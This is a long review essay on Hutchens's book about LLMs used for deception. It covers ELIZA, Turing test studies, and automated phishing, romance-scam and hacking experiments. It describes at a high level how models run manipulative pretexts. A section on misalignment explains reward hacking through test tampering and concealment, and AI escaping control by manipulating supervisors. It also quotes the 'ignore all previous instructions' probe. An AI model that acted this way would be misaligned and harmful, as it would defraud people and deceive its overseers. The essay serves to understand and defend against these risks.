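# Justin Hutchens's "The Language of Deception: Weaponizing Next Generation AI"

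## The book, its author and its history of conversational machines

*The Language of Deception: Weaponizing Next Generation AI* is a book for general readers by the security researcher Justin Hutchens. It is about large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that can converse and write code. They gain these abilities when developers train them on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Hutchens argues that the pressing danger of LLMs is that people will use their human-sounding conversation to deceive others at scale, and that fear of conscious machines distracts from this danger.

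The argument rests on an older term from computer security, social engineering, which Hutchens defines in the chapter *Social Engineering and Psychological Exploitation* as "deliberate efforts to manipulate others, often by means of deceit or misrepresentation". In security work the manipulator usually wants information, access or money. Hutchens keeps the definition morally neutral. He counts some companies among the manipulators and acknowledges that people sometimes deceive with good intentions.

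In an interview for the ITSPmagazine podcast, Hutchens recalled that in 2004, during his last year of high school, a girl he was dating drew him into a conversation about childhood pets. The next day he could not log in to his Gmail account. She had used the name of his first pet to answer his security question and reset his password. Google's software had not failed, and Hutchens concluded that the people with access to a system are its most serious weakness.

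He then spent five years in the US Air Force, working on cyber warfare, threat intelligence and vulnerability management, according to his speaker biography on InfoconDB. After that he became a consultant penetration tester, whom organisations pay to attack their systems and report the weak points. About ten years after the Gmail episode, he began building chatbots to automate social engineering. A 2025 conference biography lists him as an innovation principal at Trace3, where he advises on venture investments in business technology. He learned machine learning by using it, first in automated trading, rather than through academic research. His background gives him more authority on how an attacker would use a language model than on machine consciousness or autonomous weapons, which the book also covers.

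### Publication and structure

Wiley published the book, with a foreword by Stuart McClure. McClure was the founding author of the security manual *Hacking Exposed*. CXOTalk introduced him as the head of Cylance, a company that sold a mathematical approach to detecting threats.

Wiley's catalogue dates the book to January 2024, while the bookseller Late Knight Books lists 12 December 2023. In a conversation with ITSPmagazine, Hutchens said the book had come out "this past week" and spoke of 2023 as the current year, so December 2023 is the better date. The date of writing matters more for judging his forecasts. Hutchens drafted the text in the first part of 2023, at a quota of 900 words a day, and the bibliography includes a web page he retrieved on 28 August. The strongest public model he could test was OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023.

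The eleven chapters run in this order:

| Chapter | Title | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Artificial Social Intelligence | Language models and the social skill they display |
| 2 | Social Engineering and Psychological Exploitation | How people manipulate other people |
| 3 | A History of Technology and Social Engineering | Earlier technology in the service of deception |
| 4 | A History of Language Modeling | From hand-written rules to statistical learning |
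| 5 | Consciousness, Sentience, and Understanding | Whether machines could have minds |
| 6 | The Imitation Game | Language models as a convincing illusion |
| 7 | Weaponizing Social Intelligence | Automated manipulation |
| 8 | Weaponizing Technical Intelligence | Automated hacking |
| 9 | Multimodal Manipulation | Fake images, sound and video |
| 10 | The Future | More speculative risks |
| 11 | The Quest for Resolution | Remedies |

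Hutchens wrote the chapters as a narrative for what he calls a broad consumer audience. Seven appendices contain the code and technical detail behind his demonstrations, for developers and engineers who want to check them.

### ELIZA

Most histories of the technology behind the book begin with ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described in *ELIZA* (1966). A user typed a sentence on a remote typewriter and the program typed a reply. It had no knowledge of the world and worked from a script, a list of keywords and sentence templates that a person had written. The largest keyword dictionary Weizenbaum had tried held about 50 entries.

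Suppose a user types "I am tired of waiting". The program scans the sentence from left to right, looking up each word among its keywords and swapping the grammatical person, so that "I am" becomes "you are". It finds the keyword "I" and tries that keyword's templates in turn until one fits. The template that fits here is "you are" with any number of words on either side. The program inserts the words after "you are" into a stock sentence, producing "Is it because you are tired of waiting that you came to me". The next time a sentence fits the same template, the program uses the next stock sentence on the list, "How long have you been", followed by the user's words.

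Weizenbaum added two refinements that made the replies less mechanical. He ranked the keywords so that the program would pick the more telling word in a sentence. In his script, "my" outranks "I". If the user types "My landlord ignores me", the program answers "Your landlord ignores you" and stores a variant of that sentence for later. When the user types something without any keyword, the program usually falls back on a remark such as "Please go on", but sometimes it retrieves the stored line, "Earlier you said your landlord ignores you", which looks to the user like memory and attention.

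The script that produces these replies, DOCTOR, imitates a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum chose the role because a therapist can claim not to know something without seeming stupid. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the question has a purpose. Users of DOCTOR likewise read meaning into replies that the program does not understand.

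Historians have recently revised the popular account of ELIZA as the first chatbot. Shrager (2024) argues in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* that Weizenbaum set out to build a platform for studying how people interpret, and misinterpret, what a computer types to them, not a conversational partner. Shrager cites the subtitle of Weizenbaum's ELIZA paper, which describes a program "for the study of" communication between man and machine, the paper's proposals for experiments on users' beliefs, and an unpublished outline in Weizenbaum's papers about misunderstanding between two parties. This evidence is good but not conclusive. Weizenbaum never ran those experiments himself, and his later recollections to the writer Pamela McCorduck suggest that he simply wondered whether simple rules could produce replies that seemed complex. In *Inventing ELIZA*, Ciston, Berry and colleagues (2026), a group that includes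 Shrager, settle on a milder description of ELIZA as a chatbot inside a conversational programming environment.

That description also fits the archival record. Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025) stress that ELIZA was the general program and DOCTOR only one script for it. They count at least five major versions and found other scripts, including a mathematics tutor. People began to treat the two names as one because hardly anyone used the original program. In *ELIZA Reanimated*, Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) trace how a Lisp version spread among universities over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and how a magazine printed a short BASIC version, written by Shrager, in 1977, just as home computers went on sale. The original code lay in Weizenbaum's papers at MIT until 2021. Lane and colleagues had it running again on an emulated 1960s computer on 21 December 2024.

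None of this changes the mechanism, but it brings Weizenbaum closer to Hutchens than the popular story suggests, because both men cared more about what people would believe about the machine than about what it could do.

### From written rules to learned ones

In the chapter *A History of Language Modeling*, Hutchens sorts nearly all language software into rule-based and statistical systems. The creator of a rule-based system writes the rules of interaction, as Weizenbaum did. In a statistical system, the creator defines only how the machine will learn to interact, and the machine derives its own rules from examples. Hutchens admits that this is "somewhat of an arbitrary distinction", because statistical systems follow rules too.

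Anyone who reads ELIZA's DOCTOR script can work out every form of reply the program could give. Nobody can do the same with the billions of numbers inside an LLM, so developers have to test a model to find out what it will do, including what it will do for a fraudster.

Shrager writes that LLMs resemble ELIZA more than they resemble the AI programs of the 1970s that tried to represent meaning explicitly. In his view, LLMs also run on a script, but one that training has distilled from an enormous body of text. So far he agrees with Hutchens, but he adds that an LLM becomes as lost as ELIZA once the user changes direction or refers back to something said earlier. That was already too harsh in 2024 and is plainly wrong about current models, which keep track of very long conversations.

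The simplest statistical model only counts how often each word follows a given phrase. If the words "please reset your" occur 100 times in a collection of emails, followed 70 times by "password", 20 times by "device" and 10 times by "router", the model assigns the three continuations probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. To write, it draws one word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next word.

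Counting word sequences soon stops working, because most longer sequences never occur twice. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion possible three-word sequences. A neural network avoids the problem by computing a score for every possible next word from the text so far, even if that text was not in its training data. A standard formula then turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for "password", "device" and "router" give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

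Training corrects these guesses. If the real next word was "device", the network's error, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that word, here about 1.41. Had that probability been 0.5, the loss would have been 0.69. The training program then slightly changes every parameter, or adjustable number, in the network in the direction that would have reduced the loss. Developers repeat this step over trillions of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In the opening chapter, *Artificial Social Intelligence*, Hutchens stresses that nobody gives the machine explicit instructions for the task. It acquires grammar, facts and the conventions of polite conversation because these help to predict text.

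### The transformer, scaling and ChatGPT

The transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017, made this work on a large scale. Its central operation, attention, lets the network draw on the relevant earlier words when it processes a new one. For each word in the sentence "The bank blocked the card because it had expired", the network computes three lists of numbers: a query for what the word needs from its context, a key for what it can offer, and a value for the content to pass on. It multiplies the query of "it" by the key of each earlier word to get a score. If "card" scores 3, "bank" scores 1 and we ignore the other words, the formula above gives weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The network then blends the two values in those proportions and uses the result to update its representation of "it", which now carries mostly information about the card. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, performs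 96 such operations in parallel in each of its 96 successive layers.

Attention also sped up training. Earlier language networks processed a passage one word at a time, whereas a transformer in training processes all positions at once. This suits the graphics processors used to train neural networks, so developers could build much larger models. OpenAI went from 1.5 billion parameters in GPT-2 (2019) to 175 billion in GPT-3 (2020). Its researchers found in 2020 that each doubling of the parameters cut the loss by about 5 per cent, as long as data and computing power kept pace.

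Hutchens attributes the recent growth in ability to this scaling. On the podcast Barcode, he said ever larger networks would also be the biggest factor in further progress. He was largely right about the years up to 2023. Since late 2024, developers have also made large gains by training models on problems with checkable answers and by letting them work longer before they reply.

A model trained only to predict text is poor at conversation. It may well follow a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. OpenAI addressed this by training models with human feedback. People first write examples of good answers, which the model learns to imitate. Then people compare pairs of the model's answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. A one-point difference corresponds to a 73 per cent chance that a person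 would prefer the higher-scoring answer. Finally, the developers adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores, with a penalty that keeps it from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

This last stage complicates a description Hutchens relies on. He told ITSPmagazine that an LLM is "ultimately just an autocomplete engine", though one in which something like an understanding of the logical relations between words emerges. In the chapter *The Imitation Game* he quotes the computer scientist Murray Shanahan as saying that, in every application, an LLM only generates statistically likely continuations. That is accurate for a model after only its first training. After training from human feedback, the model still produces one token at a time, but its probabilities no longer estimate what a writer on the web would write next. They are shifted towards the kinds of answers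 the human judges liked, and people tend to like answers that are fluent, friendly and confident.

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a website for conversing with a model trained in this way, on 30 November 2022. Hutchens had already been experimenting with GPT-3. He told Barcode that with GPT-3 he had to write the beginning of an imaginary conversation and let the model continue it, while with ChatGPT and GPT-4 he could just state a role and a goal. He dates the change slightly too late, because OpenAI had offered instruction-following versions of GPT-3 since January 2022, but he is right about its importance. Users could now give GPT-4 a character in one sentence, whereas Weizenbaum had to write a script before ELIZA could play a therapist.

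## Why a machine that only seems human can deceive

A one-sentence instruction gives a model a character but not a mind, and Hutchens argues that deception does not require one. His argument runs through several chapters and comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. A language model can show social intelligence without being conscious.
2. People respond to how a conversation partner behaves, not to what lies behind the behaviour.
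3. Manipulation exploits predictable human responses.
4. So a machine needs no mind to manipulate people.

### Social skill without a mind

Hutchens defines social intelligence as the "ability to understand and effectively navigate social situations" (quoted in Samad's 2024 review of the book for E-International Relations). According to Samad, Hutchens has no doubt that modern language models have this ability. But in the chapter *The Imitation Game*, Hutchens calls them a "complex and magnificent illusion" and says they only appear to have social intelligence, awareness and emotion.

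The two statements conflict, but the argument still holds. A program can write "I'm so sorry for your loss" without feeling sorrow, so the sorrow may be an illusion. But if the program consistently picks the right moment to say this and replies fittingly to the response, it has the skill. Whether it understands anything is a separate dispute. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a man could answer questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the characters, without understanding a word. A fraudster needs only good answers, and Searle granted that the man's answers might be perfect.

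ELIZA gave early evidence for the second premise. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary had watched him work on the program for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. The tendency to read intelligence or feeling into a program because of what it types is now called the ELIZA effect. Turing had described a similar reaction in a 1948 report, quoted in Gonçalves (2025), *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, where he wrote that playing chess against a machine feels like a contest with "something alive". He added that whether we find behaviour intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing we are watching.

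But Weizenbaum's secretary knew she was typing to a program. Her reaction shows that people can confide in a machine, not that they will mistake it for a person. This difference is decisive for many frauds, because an employee who would give a password to a colleague may refuse it to a chatbot. The second premise therefore needs a small correction to say that people respond both to behaviour and to what they believe about its source, and that the true source matters only if they can find it out.

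Before Hutchens, Natale (2021) had argued in *Deceitful Media* that AI depends on users' readiness to see intelligence in it. He opens with Google's May 2018 demonstration of a telephone assistant that booked a haircut in a human-sounding voice. Samad calls Hutchens's approach novel for locating the threat in the "semblance of sentience", but what Hutchens adds to the earlier argument is an attacker who exploits that semblance.

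### How manipulation works

Hutchens describes social engineering as "exploiting expected patterns of human behavior, emotions, and social interactions". Four of these patterns recur in his interviews. People defer to authority, so an employee gives a caller her password because he says the head of IT has ordered an urgent update. They return favours (reciprocity), so someone lends an access card to the stranger who has just fixed the printer. Rapport lowers their guard, so a caller chats about football before asking which bank they use. They also want connection, so a lonely man on a dating site tells a new match the name of the street he grew up on, which is the answer to his security question.

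These responses serve people well nearly all the time and are not defects that training could remove. An office where nobody followed instructions or returned a favour would not function. A manipulator relies on these habits and needs them to work on only some of the people approached.

The girlfriend who got into Hutchens's Gmail account used three of the four, all except authority. At a party, she talked about her childhood pets, and he then told her about his. Hutchens told ITSPmagazine that he already wrote code and had broken into systems, but had not realized that he could be the weak point himself. He says he was not suspicious because people who are dating expect to ask each other such things.

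Her feelings about pets, or about him, did not affect the result. Anyone or anything asking the same question in the same setting would have got the same answer, and this is the intuition behind the argument's conclusion. But the answer depended heavily on the setting. She was his girlfriend and was standing in front of him, whereas a program writing from an unknown account has to build that trust from nothing.

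When the host, Sean Martin, asked whether it matters if a human or a machine asks for a credit card number, Hutchens agreed that it doesn't matter to the individual victim. But he thinks it matters for society, because the number of people willing to take part in fraud limits how much fraud there can be, and a program removes that limit for anyone who can pay for the computing power.

### What Turing proposed

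If the deception depends on passing for a person, it matters how well machines can do so. Turing's 1950 paper, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed a way to measure this. Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, both trying to pass as the human, and then says which is which. He predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes.

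Turing chose conversation as his test partly as a concession to critics. According to Gonçalves, he was content with chess as a first trial of machine intelligence until Geoffrey Jefferson and Michael Polanyi dismissed it because it follows fixed rules. Jefferson, a neurosurgeon, also held that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it had felt. Turing replied that by this standard we could be sure that someone thinks only by being that person, and that in practice we politely assume that other people think. He accepted that consciousness was mysterious, but did not think anyone had to solve the mystery before answering his question.

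Hutchens told Barcode that the Turing test "was never intended to be a test of consciousness", though Samad describes it as an assessment of whether machines are capable of "thought and consciousness". Turing's paper supports Hutchens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* lists the argument from consciousness among the objections that Turing answered, and it would be unlikely to appear there if consciousness were what he meant to measure. Hutchens then confuses the point by adding that Turing accepted the appearance of consciousness as a stand-in for the real thing, when Turing was proposing a substitute for thinking.

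Turing imagined a deliberate experiment, whereas Hutchens uses "natural Turing test" for an everyday online exchange in which a person must wonder whether the other party is a machine. Before LLMs, Smithsonian magazine's *Man or Computer?* remarked that the Turing test had become part of daily life. Its writer, who had taken part in a Turing test competition, told a friend to change their password after getting an email from them praising cheap medicines.

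A natural Turing test gives a person less information than Turing's game. The person has no human witness for comparison and isn't told how likely the other party is to be a machine. Hutchens pointed ITSPmagazine to figures showing that bots produce more internet traffic than humans do, but much bot traffic comes from programs that index or copy web pages, so the figures are a poor guide to how often a friendly stranger is software. Unlike Turing's judge, though, the person can take more than five minutes, ask for a meeting or call back on a known number.

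### How often people are fooled

While promoting the book, Hutchens told Barcode that LLMs had "gone way past the Turing test". His claim was premature, because the evidence for it came only in 2025. In earlier tests with two witnesses, interrogators had picked out older LLMs more than 90 per cent of the time.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, recruited 126 undergraduates at their university in San Diego and 158 online workers from the platform Prolific. In each round, an interrogator spent up to five minutes exchanging messages with a human and a machine on a split screen. Software delayed the machine's messages to imitate the time a person takes to read and type. The interrogator then chose which one seemed human. Random guessing would pick the machine half the time.

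The researchers prompted some of the models to adopt the persona of a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who mostly writes fewer than five words at a time, uses some slang, never ends a sentence with a full stop and does not pretend to know much. Without the persona, the models received little more than background information and an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. ELIZA served as a baseline. The table shows how often interrogators chose each machine over the real person.

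| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human significantly more often than the real people it competed with. ELIZA's low score rules out the possibility that they were all just guessing. The score is less useful as a measure of the ELIZA effect, because some interrogators chose ELIZA for being rude or sarcastic, which they did not expect of an AI.

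The persona made a large difference. On Gonçalves's reading, Turing would have objected to it, because he excluded machines engineered specially to pass. Jones and Bergen answer that it hardly matters whether the success is due to the model or to the person who wrote the prompt. A fraudster would write a prompt too, so they are right for Hutchens's purposes, and the study is better evidence about deception than about intelligence.

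It also suggests that people use the wrong methods to spot a machine. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. They were most accurate when they made a strange remark or tried a command such as "ignore all previous instructions". Knowing a lot about LLMs or frequently using chatbots gave no consistent advantage. Trick questions may also stop working. *The flawed Turing test*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends varying such tests and keeping them secret, because designers can prepare a machine for any test they know about.

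For real fraud, 73 per cent looks like an underestimate, because the interrogators knew that one of their two partners was a machine and were trying to identify it, while someone answering a message from the help desk usually isn't looking for one. But the interrogators had nothing to lose, the typical game contained only eight messages, and nobody asked for a password. Jones and Bergen measured whether people believed they were talking to a human, but not whether they would then do what it asked.

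Later work has mostly changed the setting instead of repeating the experiment. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) reuses 557 pairs of Jones and Bergen's conversations, with AI models as the judges. Speech was harder for machines to imitate than text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), the best system passed as human in 38 per cent of its English responses, compared with 87 per cent for real speakers. The models in that test date from 2024 and 2025, so the gap has probably narrowed.

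Group discussions gave a less clear result. Participants in *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) correctly identified human conversations, as opposed to simulated ones, 61 per cent of the time. People who only read a conversation may be easier to fool than those who take part in it. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024) found that people who only read a transcript were less accurate than the interrogators who had asked the questions, and did worse than chance. Most people who come across a conversation between strangers on social media are also only reading it.

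### Is the sentient scare a distraction?

All this supports Hutchens's claim that a machine can deceive without a mind, but his claim that people are worrying about the wrong thing needs separate support. He calls the fear that AI will become conscious, put its own interests above humanity's and turn against us the "sentient scare". In the chapter *Consciousness, Sentience, and Understanding*, he calls worries about conscious machines "a major distraction" from the real issues, although he will not dismiss them merely because they resemble science fiction.

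Hutchens doubts that LLMs are sentient mainly because they are autocomplete engines. He told Barcode that a system that guesses the next token is probably not "even remotely close to sentience". But he concedes that some understanding of the relations between words emerges from this guessing, which weakens his inference. If training a network to predict text can produce an understanding that nobody programmed, we cannot tell what else the training has produced just from the fact that the network predicts text. Hutchens partly admits this, since he presents his view as an inclination and says that we cannot measure subjective experience even in humans. He can fairly say that nobody has shown current models to be conscious, but calling them autocomplete does not prove that they are not.

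A more serious objection is that the main arguments for fearing a loss of control over AI do not depend on consciousness. They concern misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Suppose a developer rewards a model whenever its code passes certain tests. The model can earn the reward by writing good code or by tampering with the tests, and training reinforces whichever behaviour earned it. If tampering earns the reward only when supervisors fail to notice, training can reinforce concealment as well. In a more capable system with access to money, computers and other people's accounts, the same process could do great harm whether or not the system is conscious.

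Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has warned for years that AI could take over in this way, because training can reward models for scoring well instead of for helping people. His argument doesn't depend on whether the models are conscious, so a rebuttal has to address training and oversight.

Hutchens's own reasoning also implies that a machine could escape human control without having a mind. If it can manipulate people without one, it could escape by manipulating its supervisors, for example. He is right that the conscious robots in films are a poor guide to the danger, but wrong if he means that we therefore need not fear losing control of machines.

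According to the publisher's description, the book addresses that fear by including the alignment problem among its "speculative future risks", alongside wars between autonomous weapons. Hutchens also complained to Barcode that rival states were showing "a complete disregard for AI safety" in their race for supremacy. It was reasonable to put fraud first in 2023, because criminals were already committing it and a takeover was a forecast. But it was less reasonable to introduce dangerous machines through consciousness, because this gives general readers the impression that a system without feelings can be dangerous only when a malicious person uses it.

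## How the book argues that manipulation and hacking can be automated

Most of the dangers in the book involve a malicious person, and a language model helps that person mainly by saving labour. Hutchens told Barcode that social engineering is among the most effective ways into a system but is "not scalable", because it takes time to win someone's trust. An attacker can write a script that exploits a software flaw on thousands of machines overnight, but to charm passwords out of employees, the attacker has to talk to each one individually.

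An LLM removes this limit if it can keep up the conversation by itself. An autonomous social engineering system is software that uses a language model to conduct a whole manipulative conversation with no human operator. The book's description on Hutchens's website, *about sociosploit*, lists two uses for such systems, "targeted attacks" and "mass manipulation at scale".

The number of victims is the number of conversations multiplied by the share that succeed. Automation allows so many more conversations that the number of victims can rise even if the program is much less persuasive than a person.

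### The dating-site bots

Hutchens tried to automate manipulation years before LLMs could converse well. *OkStupid and Plenty of Phish* (Hutchens, 2016), a 20-minute talk at the ToorCon hacker conference in San Diego, described chatbots for the dating sites OkCupid and Plenty of Fish. As he later explained, the bots made small talk and at a random point asked about a first pet, a childhood street or a school mascot, which were common answers to security questions. He was automating what his girlfriend had done to him in 2004. The talk's abstract also covered spreading malware and finding employees of particular companies on dating sites to get into their employers' networks.

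Hutchens admitted to Barcode that anyone who talked to these bots for long would have noticed that they were machines, but he recalls that they succeeded in about 5 per cent of short conversations of 10 to 20 exchanges. At that rate, 2,000 conversations a day yield 100 disclosures. A person who could manage 20 conversations a day would get at most 20.

The 5 per cent figure is only his recollection, given in interviews about seven years after the talk, and the abstract contains no success rate. If the true rate was 0.5 per cent, 2,000 conversations a day would yield 10 disclosures, which would still be worthwhile for a program that runs unattended. But to steal an account, the attacker also has to know which account the answer opens, and many services now require a code from the owner's phone too.

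The experiment involved thousands of people on dating sites who had not agreed to take part. Hutchens's 2016 speaker biography mentioned that he had been "violating terms of service for over a decade". By 2023 he regretted the experiment and told ITSPmagazine that it was "probably not the right thing to do".

The arithmetic also holds only if the success rate stays the same as the number of conversations grows, and it may not. Dating sites can delete accounts that users report, and people learn to be wary. Hutchens no longer answers calls from numbers he doesn't recognize, because so many of them are scams. If enough people do the same, some of the gain from automation disappears, but honest strangers also find it harder to reach anyone.

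### The three GPT scenarios

When OpenAI's GPT-3 appeared, Hutchens returned to the idea and built three scenarios, but he did not release the new bots on the public. In the first, the model plays a help-desk employee who needs the target's password to install a critical update. In the second, it plays a US Social Security Administration official who warns that the target's Social Security number has been compromised and offers free credit monitoring once the target confirms the number. In the third, a common fraud against businesses, it plays a supplier's employee who says there is a problem with the supplier's bank account and asks the target's company to send its payments to a different one.

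In each case Hutchens supplied a pretext (the false identity and story), an objective and some information about the target. He told Barcode that the model often used persuasion techniques without being told to. It would tell the target that management was behind the request and that it would be in trouble if they refused, or it would be friendly to encourage a favour in return. This is his most useful observation, because it means an attacker no longer has to know how to manipulate people.

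The book offers little evidence of how well this works. O'Reilly's *LLM Pretext Engineering*, an appendix to the book, says that Hutchens ran the scenarios on a GPT-3.5 model on 4 March 2023, ten days before OpenAI released GPT-4, the model he named to Barcode. The target was simulated, and its sample replies were typed in. Such transcripts can show that the model stays in character and keeps steering towards its objective, but not how often a real accountant would redirect a payment. Hutchens never tried the systems on the public, so the book has no measured success rate for them.

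Another appendix, O'Reilly's *Attack Optimization with Monte Carlo Simulations*, has a language model play the victim as well. An attacker could then simulate many conversations and adjust the approach to a particular type of person. These simulations take few resources, but a model with no savings at risk may not react as a real victim would, which would make the results less useful.

Automated systems have since spoken to real targets. *Hacking the Human Voice*, by the security company DirectDefense, describes a contest at the hacker conference DEF CON in which teams built AI voice agents to phone people at assigned companies. The contestants could monitor the calls but were not allowed to speak. DirectDefense won, and one of its agents persuaded a person to open a phishing page and read out an error code. The account is the winner's own and omits the number of failed calls, so it shows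 that such an attack can work but not how often.

### Equal persuasion at a lower price

The data are better for phishing, in which a message tricks people into opening a harmful link or giving up information. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. They randomly divided them into four groups of about 25.

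One group received an ordinary scam email, and 12 per cent clicked on the link. A second group received an email, written by human experts for the whole group, inviting them to join a research project, and 54 per cent clicked. For the third group, software built on language models searched the web for each participant, compiled a profile and wrote a personal email. Again, 54 per cent clicked. The same software wrote the fourth group's emails, but a person could correct them before they were sent, which raised the rate only to 56 per cent.

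With groups this small, the margin of error on the difference between two of them is nearly 30 percentage points, so the identical 54 per cent is partly luck. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) describes a much larger study with a similar result. Researchers sent 9,000 people at a large university emails that seemed to come from inside their own organisation, and those written by an LLM were as effective as those written by communications professionals.

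The main difference is cost. When Heiding and colleagues did the software's work by hand, they needed about 34 minutes per person, including 23 for research. The software did it for about four cents. They then estimated what a criminal would earn, assuming that a successful attack brings in $136 and that 2.35 per cent of clicks lead to one. The table shows the calculation for this middle case.

| | Human experts | AI alone |
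|---|---|---|
| Recipients who click | 54% | 54% |
| Expected income per email | $1.73 | $1.72 |
| Human work per email | 30 minutes | 1 minute |
| Expected income per hour of work | $3.46 | $103 |

The expert would earn more in an honest job, even at the average Russian wage of $5.47 an hour that the researchers use for comparison, but the user of the AI system would not, although its emails persuade no more people than the expert's. These figures illustrate Hutchens's argument.

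Heiding and colleagues estimate that a criminal would spend about $16,000 building the system. After running costs and a minute's labour, each email earns about $1.58, so the criminal would recover that sum after roughly 10,200 emails, or about 54,000 if only 0.6 per cent of clicks lead to a payment. This conversion rate is the weak point of the estimate, because the researchers had no credible figure for fraud and borrowed one from legitimate marketing. They also leave out the time it takes to turn a click into money, and concede that their profit estimates are therefore probably too high.

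Results on older people are less dramatic. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, report that AI-generated emails "compromised" 11 per cent of 108 senior volunteers, meaning that they clicked. Nobody took money or banking information from them. Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* adds that the same test used nine different emails generated by five chatbots, and that four of the emails drew no clicks. About a dozen clicks are too few to rank the chatbots.

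*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) puts the usual rate in controlled phishing tests at roughly 9 to 20 per cent, so 11 per cent is unremarkable. The test that produced the 11 per cent figure also didn't include emails written by people. It gives no reason to think that AI makes phishing unusually persuasive, but the argument about scale doesn't depend on that.

### Romance scams and the price of labour

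Hutchens is most interested in frauds that depend on a relationship, unlike a phishing email, which needs only one click. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) studied romance-baiting, in which a scammer befriends or courts someone by text message for weeks and then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Criminal syndicates run these frauds from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, largely with trafficked workers.

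The researchers tested whether a language model could build a relationship the way scammers do. For seven days, 22 volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. The volunteers believed that both were people, but one was an LLM agent. Both partners followed an agenda based on scammers' playbooks but limited to friendship. The agent kept summaries of earlier days, delayed its replies, made small typing errors and went offline at night. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

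Ten volunteers (46 per cent) installed the app for the agent, and four (18 per cent) did so for the human. They also rated the agent as more trustworthy and sent it most of their messages. Some had doubts about the agent but accepted its excuses. When it forgot a name, it apologised for being forgetful. One volunteer asked the agent whether it was using AI to answer, and believed its reply that it was typing between work projects.

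This supports Hutchens more directly than anything in the book, since the volunteers didn't know a machine was involved and the agent got them to act. But the study probably overstates the agent's advantage. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, not experienced fraudsters. They also recommended a puzzle app, while the agent recommended a productivity app. And the volunteers had instructions to keep talking, whereas a real target can stop replying.

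The same paper contains the best evidence that machines will not take over fraud quickly. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked inside the scam operations, most of them trafficking survivors. All 34 of those interviewed from late 2024 onwards said that workers used ChatGPT every day, but mainly to translate messages, polish their tone and draft replies for a person to paste in. Nobody reported a fully automated scam. The main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than a model.

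Hutchens underestimates this coercion when he points to a shortage of willing fraudsters, although he does mention that scammers exploit people in bad situations. A syndicate that can force people to work doesn't need willing ones, so it gains less from automation than his argument implies. Its workers already copy and paste from scripts, so a model that drafts the same friendly messages may add little.

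The model also does not replace everyone. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 per cent of the staff found targets and built up their trust, almost entirely through text messages. The syndicates assign the final stage, persuading the victim to invest, to their most skilled people, and insiders considered it too important to automate. Gressel and colleagues expect people to keep doing this work even as the earlier stages are automated.

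Prices for using models have been falling, and police raids make it riskier to invest in a compound full of captive workers. The researchers were already seeing more automation in the early stages. For now, small operators probably gain the most, because they have no captive workforce and could not otherwise run thousands of conversations.

### From manipulation to hacking

In the chapter *Weaponizing Technical Intelligence*, Hutchens extends the argument from manipulating people to hacking computers. A model that writes code can also handle the formats programs use to exchange requests, so it can turn a goal stated in English into commands a computer will carry out.

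Once malware has infected a computer, a person elsewhere usually controls it, which security specialists call command and control. In his demonstration, Hutchens replaced that person with an OpenAI model. He gave the model the address of a target system and the goal of breaking into it. A short program passed the model's commands to a computer and sent back the results. The model first identified the services running on the target, then chose attacks to suit them.

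The new element was that the model decided on each step after seeing the result of the last one, whereas an ordinary script repeats the steps its author wrote. In his interviews, Hutchens describes the model looking for weaknesses and trying attacks, but not getting in. He put its skill at about the level of a proficient "script kiddie", a novice who relies on attacks that other people have written.

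He expected this to change quickly. He told Barcode that there might be fully automated attackers on the level of an advanced persistent threat (APT) in "two to three years' time". An APT is a well-resourced group, often working for a state, that can stay hidden in a victim's network for months. The interview dates from around the book's release in December 2023, so his forecast was for late 2025 to late 2026.

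State-backed groups have adopted the method. MITRE's *Generate Malicious Commands*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques, records that APT28 used a language model in a malware campaign. Western governments link APT28 to Russian military intelligence. MITRE notes that commands generated this way may be harder to detect because they keep changing.

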